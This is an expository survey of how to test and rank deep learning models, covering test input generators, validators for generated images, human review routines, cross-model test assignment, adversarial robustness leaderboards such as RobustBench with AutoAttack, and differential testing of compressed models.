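*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes two extensions. DeepAtash searches for failures in a chosen part of the map, such as one that is common in use but was rare in training. DeepTheia extracts the features from a neural network and alters pictures with a diffusion model, so nobody has to define axes or drawing rules.

### Searching for roads in a simulator

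A wrong steering angle on one camera image may do no harm if the next angle corrects it. Only a whole drive shows whether the car stays in its lane, so testers use a simulator. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion both ran their roads in the BeamNG simulator. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search-based and fuzz testing (SBFT) contest that also used BeamNG.

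Each of the six competing programs supplied roads as lists of points. The organisers' software joined the points into a smooth two-lane road and rejected any road that crossed itself, turned too sharply or didn't fit the map. A fixed driver then tried to keep to the right-hand lane. A drive counted as a failure when the share of the car outside the lane exceeded a set tolerance, such as 0.5 for half the car.

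The competition used two fixed drivers: BeamNG.AI, which knows the shape of the whole road in advance, and DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. The organisers ranked the test generators by how varied the failures they caused were, which is the reverse of ranking models. The winning generator, CRAG, averaged 43.3 failures against BeamNG.AI and 6.0 against DAVE-2 in three-hour runs.

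These results don't show that DAVE-2 drives better, because the test conditions differed. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h with a tolerance of 0.85, and DAVE-2 at up to 25 km/h with a tolerance of 0.1. CRAG also produced about twice as many roads for BeamNG.AI in the same three hours. To rank drivers, a tester would need to run them all on the same roads with the same speed limit and tolerance. The ranking could still depend on the tolerance chosen, since a high tolerance favours a driver that often drifts slightly over the line over one that seldom errs but then leaves the lane completely, and a low tolerance does the reverse.

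The generator can affect the order as well. BeamNG.AI had more failures than DAVE-2 with five of the six generators, but fewer with RoadSign, an average of 1.8 against 2.4. Chance could explain a difference between such small numbers. The size of the gap also depends on the generator. WOGAN found 22.8 failures for BeamNG.AI and only 0.4 for DAVE-2. None of these counts shows how the same driver would do on a real road.

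### One model, different generators

Results from different image generators differ at least as much. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four of them: SINVAD, the fuzzer DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault finds the neurons whose activity is most strongly linked to a network's wrong answers and changes an image's pixels to excite them. AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, makes the network fail.

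Each generator produced tests for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 on ImageNet. The experiment was repeated ten times, each time with a new set of 100 seed pictures that the network labelled correctly. The table gives the share of seeds that led to a failure and the time per picture. It also gives LPIPS as a measure of naturalness, which uses another neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. Lower values mean that the test looks more like its seed. Diversity is measured by the standard deviation of the size of the changes.

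| Generator | Pictures | Seeds leading to a failure | LPIPS | Diversity | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | Digits | 71.4% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| DeepHunter | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46 |
| DeepHunter | ImageNet | 34.0% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | Digits | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| DeepFault | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 743 |
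| AdvGAN | Digits | 99.1% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 16 |
| AdvGAN | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25 |
| AdvGAN | ImageNet | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60 |
| SINVAD | Digits | 89.0% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 58 |
| SINVAD | CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87 |
| SINVAD | ImageNet | 100% (invalid) | 0.94 | 0 | 540 |

The digit network would seem nearly flawless if tested only with DeepFault, but hopeless if tested with AdvGAN. SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is worthless because Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its VAE to such large and varied photographs, and it produced invalid pictures, some of them completely black.

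Their measures of quality are also rather crude. LPIPS penalizes generators that make something new, since a realistic picture of a different stop sign would score poorly for not resembling the seed. The diversity score would be high for one kind of blur at many strengths but zero for ten different alterations of equal size. Neither measure shows whether the label is still correct.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, asked 364 people to judge pictures produced by a search program. They ran the program with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model in turn, starting each time from 100 vectors and keeping those whose pictures the classifier labelled correctly. The program reduces the gap between the classifier's confidence in the expected label and its highest confidence in any other label. This gap guides the search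 even before the label changes. If the program makes no progress, it takes larger steps.

With the larger of two initial step sizes, at least 97% of the usable seeds led to a misclassification for every classifier tested, so this rate can't be used to rank them. The table shows how many of the misclassified images people recognised as valid pictures with the original label.

| Pictures | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
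|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model was the best generator for photographs and the worst for digits, perhaps because it was trained on colour pictures. The VAE was poor at photographs even before the search began. When it rebuilt 100 teddy bear photographs, the classifier recognised 14 of them, and it would be wrong to count the other 86 as failures of the classifier.

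Good photographs take longer to generate. The diffusion model needed about two seconds for each ImageNet picture, compared with 12 milliseconds for the VAE and 21 for the GAN. A full search makes up to 250 rounds of 25 pictures, so the diffusion model can take more than three hours for one seed. But starting from a ready-made diffusion model can save training time. Maryam and colleagues adapted one to teddy bears and pizzas in half an hour, whereas the ImageNet GAN took 15 days to train.

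### Staying close to the average picture

A tester can get more valid pictures from a GAN by keeping its vectors near the average one. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied the usual way of doing this, *truncation*:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here w is a vector, w̄ is the average vector, and ψ is a setting between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1, w stays the same. Lower values of ψ make the pictures more typical but less varied.

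The researchers collected 25 pictures near a classifier's decision boundary at each setting, and two people judged whether each was a valid example of its class. On digits 11 of the 25 were valid without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were 13, 17 and 16. With so few pictures, a difference of one or two means nothing, but the gain on digits from moderate truncation is substantial. It came at a price, as the average LPIPS distance between valid digits fell from 0.19 to 0.15. (Here a high LPIPS is good, because it compares the tests with one another.)

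Lowering ψ separately for each seed, only until the picture became usable, required far fewer seeds per valid failure on digits. It found 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, whereas a fixed ψ of 0.6 found 20 from 455. On CIFAR-10 it saved almost nothing. An even simpler method, which lowers ψ until the classifier's prediction changes, did very well on pictures of clothing, with 25 valid failures from 93 seeds, but needed 499 seeds to find 19 on digits.

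Merabishvili and colleagues report a "fault rate", which is the number of valid failures divided by the number of seeds tried. For the same clothing classifier, it ranged from 3.5% to 26.8% depending on the search and its settings, so these also have to be the same for A, B and C. Strong truncation might also overrate a model that is weak on odd-looking signs, because the tests would contain few of them.

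### Generator families compared

| Family | Access to the model | What it reaches | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes guided by neurons (DeepHunter, DeepFault) | Internal neuron values | Pictures near a seed | From under a second to 18 minutes per picture |
| Trained patterns (AdvGAN) | Answers only, as Mzoughi and colleagues class it | Pictures near a seed | Training a GAN, then 16 to 60 seconds per picture |
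| Latent-space search (SINVAD, GANs, diffusion models) | Answers, usually with confidence scores | New pictures like those the generator learned from | Training or adapting the generator, and people to check the results |
| Drawing rules (DeepJanus, DeepHyperion) | Answers with confidence scores, or the car's position | New shapes that the rules allow | Experts to write the rules and choose the features |
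| Simulator search (SBFT competition) | The ability to run the driver | Whole drives, including the effects of steering errors | A simulator, and between about half a minute and two minutes per road |

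## Checking that generated inputs are valid and correctly labelled

A generator's failure count is fair only if the generated images still match their labels. Invalid or mislabelled tests waste time in debugging, and in a ranking they can also change the order of the models, because they rarely affect all models equally.

### What can be wrong with a test

Suppose the carmaker's generator starts from a picture of a 30 speed limit sign. If it darkens the picture until nothing is visible, the input is invalid because no answer is correct, and the tester should discard it.

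If the alteration turns the 30 into an 80, the picture is still valid but its label is wrong. The generator then records a failure for a model that correctly answers 80 and a pass for one that incorrectly answers 30. The tester can keep the picture but has to correct the label.

A picture can also be recognisable but unrealistic. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses a language model to edit captions, then generates pictures from them. One caption describes a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. A classifier that misses the dragonfly has made a real mistake, so the test is usable, but the failure is almost no evidence of how often the classifier will fail in use.

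Generated pictures might also lower a model's accuracy just because they look artificial. To check, Sivakumar and colleagues generated pictures from unedited captions, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The carmaker could run the same check on A, B and C, in case one of them is unusually sensitive to the generator's style.

### How automated validators work

An automated validator usually relies on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on the same pictures as the model under test, so it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects an input if the quality of the rebuilt picture falls below a threshold. The two best-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, differ mainly in how they set that threshold.

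DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. It needs a second collection of pictures from outside the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier. The program tries many thresholds on the two collections and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

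Precision is the share of rejected pictures that are outsiders, and recall is the share of outsiders that the validator rejects. The best threshold scored 0.99 for digits against clothing, and 0.94 for house numbers against CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. These tests were easy, though, and a threshold that separates digits from clothing won't necessarily separate legible digits from ones that a generator has made illegible.

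SelfOracle sets its threshold using only the training pictures. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the autoencoder's errors on those pictures. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 1%, and sets the threshold at the error that only 1% of the distribution exceeds. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle to warn of driving failures before they happen. In the paper's experiments, a 5% setting produced false alarms 10–11% of the time, so the chosen rate is only a rough guide on new data.

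### How well validators agree with people

Riccio and Tonella checked both validators against human judgement. They ran five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which alters values in the early layers of a generative network. Each produced 100 misclassified pictures meant to show a handwritten 5, 100 meant to show a 5 on a house, and 20 meant to show a pizza. (DeepJanus skipped the pizzas for lack of suitable drawing rules.)

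The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and had two of them look at each picture. For digits, people chose one of the ten classes or said that the picture showed no digit. The researchers dropped a picture if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid. The last column of the table gives the share of valid pictures that still had their original label.

| Task | Generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Valid to people | Label kept |
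|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Digits | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
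| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average the validators accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people on 78%. People found most of the pictures valid, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. The 78% agreement is therefore a weaker result than Riccio and Tonella suggest when they call it a good match.

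The digits show the problem most clearly. Among those on which the two assessors agreed, people had recognised every digit that either validator rejected. DeepXplore and DLFuzz leave faint noise on the background, which is pure black in the training pictures. The autoencoders reconstruct this noise badly, but people ignore it. Both validators also accepted all 19 pictures that people called invalid. Eighteen came from DeepXplore, whose lighting change turned some pictures almost entirely white or black.

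On house numbers, DeepJanus generated black-and-white digits, unlike the colour photographs in the training set. The validators rejected nearly all of them, though people could recognise 61%. On ImageNet, the autoencoders accepted invalid images, because training on such varied photographs let them rebuild almost anything, including SINVAD pictures that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

### When the label changes

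Neither validator checks the label, and wrong labels are often a bigger problem than invalid inputs. People judged 90% of SINVAD's house-number images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Most of the images were therefore readable pictures of another digit, yet any answer other than 5 counted as an error. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house-number images still matched their label.

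These percentages apply to one class per task, and the pizza figures are based on at most 20 pictures per generator. But newer generators have the same problem. Maryam and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate pictures of teddy bears, and of the 87 that were misclassified, 36 were valid but no longer showed a teddy bear. The researchers had chosen not to use automated validators because these miss such changes.

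How often a generated picture keeps its intended label also depends on the search method. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge separately the label, realism and ambiguity of pictures from three generators. Their own generator, HyNeA, uses the classifier's gradients to adjust a diffusion model for one picture at a time. Mimicry mixes the latent vectors of two GAN pictures, and GIFTbench searches a diffusion model's latent space by making random changes.

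| Generator | Label kept | Realism (0 to 1) | People unsure of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and GIFTbench contributed four pictures. Agreement among the raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

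### Invalid tests and coverage

Invalid tests can also raise *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. A network has no separate error-handling code, so an invalid image passes through the same neurons as a valid one.

Dola and colleagues measured the effect of invalid tests on neuron coverage, using DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a concolic testing tool on eight networks for digits and house numbers. On the smallest, LeNet-1, the first 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 36 of the 52 neurons. Adding the first 100 invalid tests raised this to 42, so a tester aiming for high coverage would have had a reason to keep them.

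Across all the networks, generators and four coverage measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. That figure is inflated because a third of the comparisons involved the concolic tool, for which DAIV accepted no tests, so valid tests could not cover more. In the remaining comparisons the share was just under 60%, which still makes coverage a poor sign of test quality.

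On average, DAIV classed 42% of the generated tests as invalid. This figure is probably too high, since Riccio and Tonella found that DAIV rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read. It also depends on the validator. Using PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, the researchers rejected every DLFuzz digit, while DAIV had rejected fewer than half for each network.

For ranking, differences in rejection rate between networks matter more than the average rate. When DeepXplore changed only the lighting, DAIV rejected 94% of the tests for LeNet-1 and 63% for LeNet-5, but under 1% for LeNet-4. Even if DAIV is too strict, differences that large make the raw failure counts hard to compare.

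### A ranking reversed by bad tests

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts against each of the carmaker's models A and B. It reports 200 failures for A and 150 for B, so B looks better. Reviewers then find that half of A's failures and a fifth of B's come from invalid or mislabelled tests.

| Model | Attempts | Reported failures | Bad tests among them | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
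| A | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 | 150 | 30 | 120 |

A now has fewer failures than B. The order would have stayed the same if an equal share of each model's failures had been confirmed, whatever that share was. It reverses here because only 50% of A's failures were confirmed, compared with 80% of B's. With these raw counts, A moves ahead if its confirmed share is below three quarters of B's.

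Such a difference can easily arise when A is the better model. A generator may have to distort an image more before a better model fails, so more of that model's failures will be images that nobody can read. In the DeepJanus experiments on digits, people recognised fewer of the better network's failures than of the poorer network's. Raw failure counts can therefore be biased against the better model.

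The passes can change the result too. If a third of A's 800 passes were on unreadable pictures and all of B's were on good ones, A would have failed 100 of about 633 valid tests, or 16%. B would have failed 120 of 970, or 12%, and would be ahead again. (This treats all the bad tests among the failures as invalid.)

### Reducing the amount of human review

Checking every picture by hand soon becomes a lot of work. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to share it between people and a program. The program computes 13 measures of how an altered picture differs from its original and feeds them to a small classifier trained on a hand-labelled portion of the pictures. The classifier decides the cases it is confident about. A person labels a batch of the others, the classifier retrains, and the cycle repeats until no pictures are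 left.

One trial involved a company that inspects power lines. The company had altered photographs from South Korea to imitate Canadian rain, fog and snow, and only 54.2% of the 6,493 altered pictures in the final set were valid. Some had turned into a complete white-out. Company experts also checked that any defect in the original, such as a cracked insulator, was still visible, so "valid" here also meant correctly labelled.

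When people labelled 19.5% of the pictures, 96% of all decisions were correct. To reach 99%, people had to label 43%. On a public set of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, they had to label 48.8% to reach 96% and 82.1% to reach 99%. These accuracies count the human labels as correct, so the classifier's error rate on the pictures it decided itself is higher than the overall error rate. In the 99% run on CIFAR-10, the classifier was wrong on about 5.6% of those pictures.

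An object detector can check the label directly. Sivakumar and colleagues keep a generated picture only if a detector finds the labelled object in it. They compared the detector with seven people on 699 pictures, and the detector and the people agreed on 521. The detector rejected 99 pictures in which people saw the object and passed 79 in which they did not. Its reported precision was 84%, so about one in six accepted pictures lacked the object.

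The search may produce more pictures that lack the labelled object, because each round builds on the caption whose picture gave a classifier the highest loss, and a picture without the object is likely to give a high loss. A detector used to filter out these pictures can favour one of the models. If it misses the same dim signs as model A, it will throw out tests that A would have failed.

A language model can check text inputs. *XMutant* (2025) had ChatGPT classify each altered film review as positive, negative or invalid five times, because its answers varied. The model also makes errors, so a tester still needs some human labels to measure them.

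### A routine for human review

Manual inspection is already common practice, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). For a ranking, the carmaker has to do it separately for each model:

1. Draw a random sample of failures and a random sample of passes for each model. Mix them together and hide the model's name, its answer and the generator's label. Merabishvili and colleagues similarly removed all details of a picture's origin before showing it to their two assessors.
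2. Have two people label each picture independently. Let them choose from all the signs, with extra options for "not a road sign" and "can't tell". A question such as "Is this a 30 limit?" makes it too easy to say yes. Include a few obvious pictures to catch careless answers.
3. Send disagreements to a third person and report how many there were. Discarding them removes the hardest pictures. In Riccio and Tonella's study this was about a quarter to a third of the house numbers.
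4. Drop the invalid pictures and compare the model's answers with the new labels on the rest. Some failures will turn out to be correct answers, and some passes will turn out to be errors.
5. Publish the confirmed share of failures for each model, and recompute the ranking.

The corrected failure rate on the valid tests is

$$r = \frac{F c + P m}{F v_F + P v_P}$$

where F and P are the numbers of recorded failures and passes. Of the sampled failures, c is the share that reviewers confirm and v_F the share that are valid pictures. Of the sampled passes, m is the share that turn out to be errors and v_P the share that are valid.

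A small review may not show which model has fewer real failures. If reviewers checked 50 recorded failures per model and confirmed 25 for A and 40 for B, the estimated totals would again be 100 and 120, but the 95% margins would be roughly ±24 for A and ±14 for B, too wide to rank the models. In that case, the carmaker would do better to review all 350 recorded failures, which is still far less work than checking all 2,000 attempts, and sample only the passes.

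## Choosing between shared tests and tests made for each model

After checking the tests, the carmaker must decide which ones to run on each model, and that choice can determine the ranking. Suppose a search program finds 500 road signs that model A misreads. If all three models are tested on those signs, A fails every one, so B and C look better no matter how good A is. Running a separate search for each model avoids this, but then the models are tested on different signs, and a search that is good at finding A's errors may be bad at finding B's.

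### Three ways to assign the tests

A *fixed shared suite* is a single set of tests, such as a standard set of corruptions, chosen without looking at the candidates' answers. It is usually the safest basis for a ranking, but it can miss failures that only a search would find.

A *separate search per model* uses the same generator, seeds and budget against each candidate. It suits a security tester, who wants to know how hard it is to make a particular model fail. But even with the same budget, the search may work better on some models than on others. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* that a compressed model may store its weights as whole numbers, for which gradients are undefined. A gradient search wouldn't work on such a model, so the model might look faultless.

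A *cross-matrix* reuses the tests from the separate searches, but scores each model only on tests made against the others. If r_ij is the failure rate of model i on the tests made against model j, the score of model i among n models is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}$$

### A cross-matrix for three models

In this invented example, each search produced 500 tests that its target model was confirmed to fail. Each model therefore fails all the tests made against it, and its score excludes them.

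| Tests made against | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100%) | 24% | 30% |
| B | 20% | (100%) | 32% |
| C | 22% | 26% | (100%) |
| Cross-matrix score | 21% | 25% | 31% |

A has the best score, although it would come last if the carmaker used only the tests made against A. Pooling all 1,500 tests would give the same order, because 500 tests were made against each model. Pooling distorts the ranking when the searches find different numbers of failures. With 300 tests made against A, 300 against B and only 100 against C, the pooled failure rates are 55% for A, 57% for B and 41% for C, so C comes first.

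The cross-matrix has its own bias against models that are related to each other. Suppose B is a compressed copy of A, so the two fail on many of the same pictures. B's failure rate on A's tests might then be 54% instead of 24%, and A's on B's tests 50% instead of 20%. A would now score 36% and B 40%, while C would still score 31% and move from last place to first.

The carmaker could score each model without the tests made against its relatives. That gives 22% for A, 26% for B and 31% for C, which restores the order, but A and C now have no tests in common. A better remedy is to search for failures of a fourth model, unrelated to the candidates, and run all three on the tests found. The carmaker would have to know where each model came from, which a vendor may not disclose. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes a similar precaution by excluding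 three classifiers built on the saved weights of its generating models.

Shared tests can also rank unrelated models unfairly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) studied how well adversarial examples made against one network work on another, comparing ordinary networks with robust ones, which had been trained to resist such examples. Examples made against ordinary networks worked well on both kinds, but examples made against robust networks worked poorly on ordinary ones. Suppose A is robust, B and C are ordinary, and each is tested on examples made against the other two. A faces two sets of effective tests while B and C each face only one, so the most robust model could come last.

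Comparing the models two at a time, on tests made against the third, removes that imbalance. In the table above, A beats B on C's tests (failing 22% against B's 26%), A beats C on B's tests (20% against 32%), and B beats C on A's tests (24% against 30%). This doesn't help when models are related. If B were a compressed copy of A, A would fail 50% of B's tests and lose to C, which fails 32%.

### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

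Leaderboards for resistance to attack are the best-developed example of separate searches. They rank models by *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every permitted change:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\}$$

Here x_i is a picture, y_i is its correct label, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The main contest on RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, uses the small CIFAR-10 photographs and allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

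Nobody can try every change to a picture, so a program searches for one that makes the model fail. If the search finds nothing, the picture counts in the model's favour, even though a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak search makes it too high.

The error can differ between models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports results for ImageNet classifiers under two attacks. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, a wide residual network scored 48.4% and a small transformer 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, the residual network fell to 42.4% and the transformer to 43.1%. The test used 1,000 pictures, so the final gap is seven pictures, too few to show which model is better. But a buyer who saw only the results of the weaker attack would have been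 too confident that the residual network was better.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. The same method with a loss that doesn't change if all of the network's outputs are multiplied by a constant. Such scaling leaves the labels alone but can make the usual gradient almost vanish.
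3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

The tester doesn't have to tune step sizes or other settings for each model, which removes a common cause of weak attacks. RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models whose answers are partly random, and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify a picture. These designs often defeat gradient attacks without making a model much more robust. Excluding them makes the ranking more reliable, but a buyer considering such a model will have to test it separately.

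Even this set of attacks can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a sign that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the reduction from the gradient attacks.

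Testers sometimes shorten the procedure to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps instead of 100 and omits the FAB attack. These changes give scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper argues that its comparisons are still fair because it tests every model the same way. That is reasonable for large gaps, but the error for one model could be larger than the half-point average, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one model is better.

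### Where the leaderboard stands

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across four RobustBench contests. The main CIFAR-10 contest had 98, all published between 2018 and 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.4%. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, the leader had 73.71%, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021.

A standard attack isn't always enough, as the results for the runner-up, MeanSparse, show. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the leading model's network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. But it scores only 73.10% under an *adaptive attack*, one designed for a particular defence, which replaces the extra operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Adding MeanSparse therefore appears to raise the leading model's score by 1.57 points, but the adaptive attack shows a drop of 0.61. The same thing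 happened on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adaptive attack, just behind a model with 42.66%. Bunzel still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, because *VanillaBench* ranks by the AutoAttack score.

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. This gives the tightest bound, but the attack budgets are no longer equal, because some models attract more attackers than others. A model may rank high partly because nobody has tried very hard to break it. For the carmaker, the sensible course is to run the same standard attack on A, B and C first, and then spend the same number of hours on an adaptive attack against each.

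The robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared them with standard networks of the same or a similar design and found that their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points in the main CIFAR-10 contest and 8.5 on ImageNet. A carmaker more concerned about rain than attackers might reasonably reject the top model. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use, because the changes the test permits may not represent all realistic threats.

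### Reusing tests made for other models

Searching for tests separately for every candidate model takes time. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) asked in *GIST* how much of that work a tester can avoid by reusing tests made against earlier models. They trained five types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and five types of language model on film reviews, each from ten random starting points. They then generated tests against all 100 models, using a fuzzer and a GAN-based generator for the image classifiers and a word-changing program for the language models.

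For each model, they grouped the failing inputs into clusters of similar failures, or fault types. They retrained some models on part of one cluster to check that this corrected the rest of it more than it corrected other clusters, which it did. If F_O is the set of fault types revealed by the model's own tests, and F_R the set revealed by borrowed tests, then the coverage of fault types is

$$P = \frac{|F_R \cap F_O|}{|F_O|}$$

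In its first phase, preparation, GIST treats each existing model in turn as if it were new and checks whether tests made against similar models cover more of its fault types. Tambon and colleagues tried six measures of similarity, including differences in the models' output probabilities and in their internal representations. No measure was best everywhere, but for each test generator they found one that worked fairly well. In the second phase, GIST uses that measure to choose tests for a new model.

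A well-chosen test set from one earlier model covered roughly 20–45% of the new model's fault types, and four sets together usually covered about 60–80%. Choosing by similarity helped less than these figures suggest, because several random sets also worked well. For the DenseNet image classifiers and the fuzzer, four sets from the most similar models covered a median of 72%, compared with 69% for four random sets. On film reviews, sets from the four most similar models did worse than random sets, because those models tended to be near-copies with the same faults. Taking one set from each of four model types worked better; for the RoBERTa language model, coverage was 74% against 69%.

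Generating fuzzed tests took between about 2,000 and 8,000 seconds per model, whereas choosing existing tests took at most 20 seconds. But preparation for fault types took nearly 10,000 seconds, so choosing existing tests generally became worthwhile only after two to four new models.

Ranking models with borrowed tests could penalize a model for being closely related to one the tests were made for. In Tambon and colleagues' results, four sets of fuzzed tests covered over 80% of the fault types of the two VGG networks, but only about 72% for the other three network types. With the GAN-based tests, coverage ranged from 58% for a small residual network to 76% for VGG19. One likely reason is that VGG16 and VGG19 are closely related, and tests made against one tended to work well on the other. Tambon and colleagues measured kinds of faults, not failure rates, so their figures don't show how large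 the ranking penalty would be.

### Searching for disagreements

*Differential testing* compares two models directly by running both on the same inputs and searching for triggering inputs, on which the models disagree.

Inputs made to fool one model may be almost useless for this purpose. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 18 of 10,000 adversarial pictures of handwritten digits were triggering inputs. The finding comes from Tian and colleagues, who compared three networks with their compressed copies and obtained an average of 18.6. A network and its compressed copy are extremely closely related, so the figure for independently trained networks could be much higher.

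Tian and colleagues built DFLARE, a search that works when only the models' output probabilities are available. It alters a seed repeatedly and keeps a change if it widens the gap between the original and compressed models' confidence in their shared answer, or if it produces a new combination of outputs. DFLARE found a triggering input from every seed for all 21 pairs of models, so its success rate can't rank them, but the number of attempts it needed varied. For one CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 4.7 attempts for a pruned copy, from which the developers had removed some weights, and 10.2 for a quantized copy, which stores its weights less precisely.

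The quantized copy therefore seems to imitate the original more closely, but the pruned copy had a higher held-out accuracy, at 89.9% compared with 88.9% for the quantized copy and 89.4% for the original.

### How DiffGAN works

DiffGAN searches the latent space of a GAN. It needs only the models' output probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Train a GAN on the available test pictures and on rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred and brightened copies of them.
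2. Start with 100 random latent vectors.
3. Turn each vector into a picture, run both models on it, and save the picture if their labels differ.
4. Score each vector z for disagreement and for diversity.
5. Keep the most promising vectors, combine and slightly alter them, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

The disagreement score is

$$D(z) = \lVert Y_1 - Y_2 \rVert + \mathbf{1}\{\text{the labels differ}\}$$

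where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two models' lists of output probabilities. The added 1 ensures that a picture with two different labels beats any picture with a single label. The diversity score is the distance from the new picture to the nearest of several typical pictures already saved.

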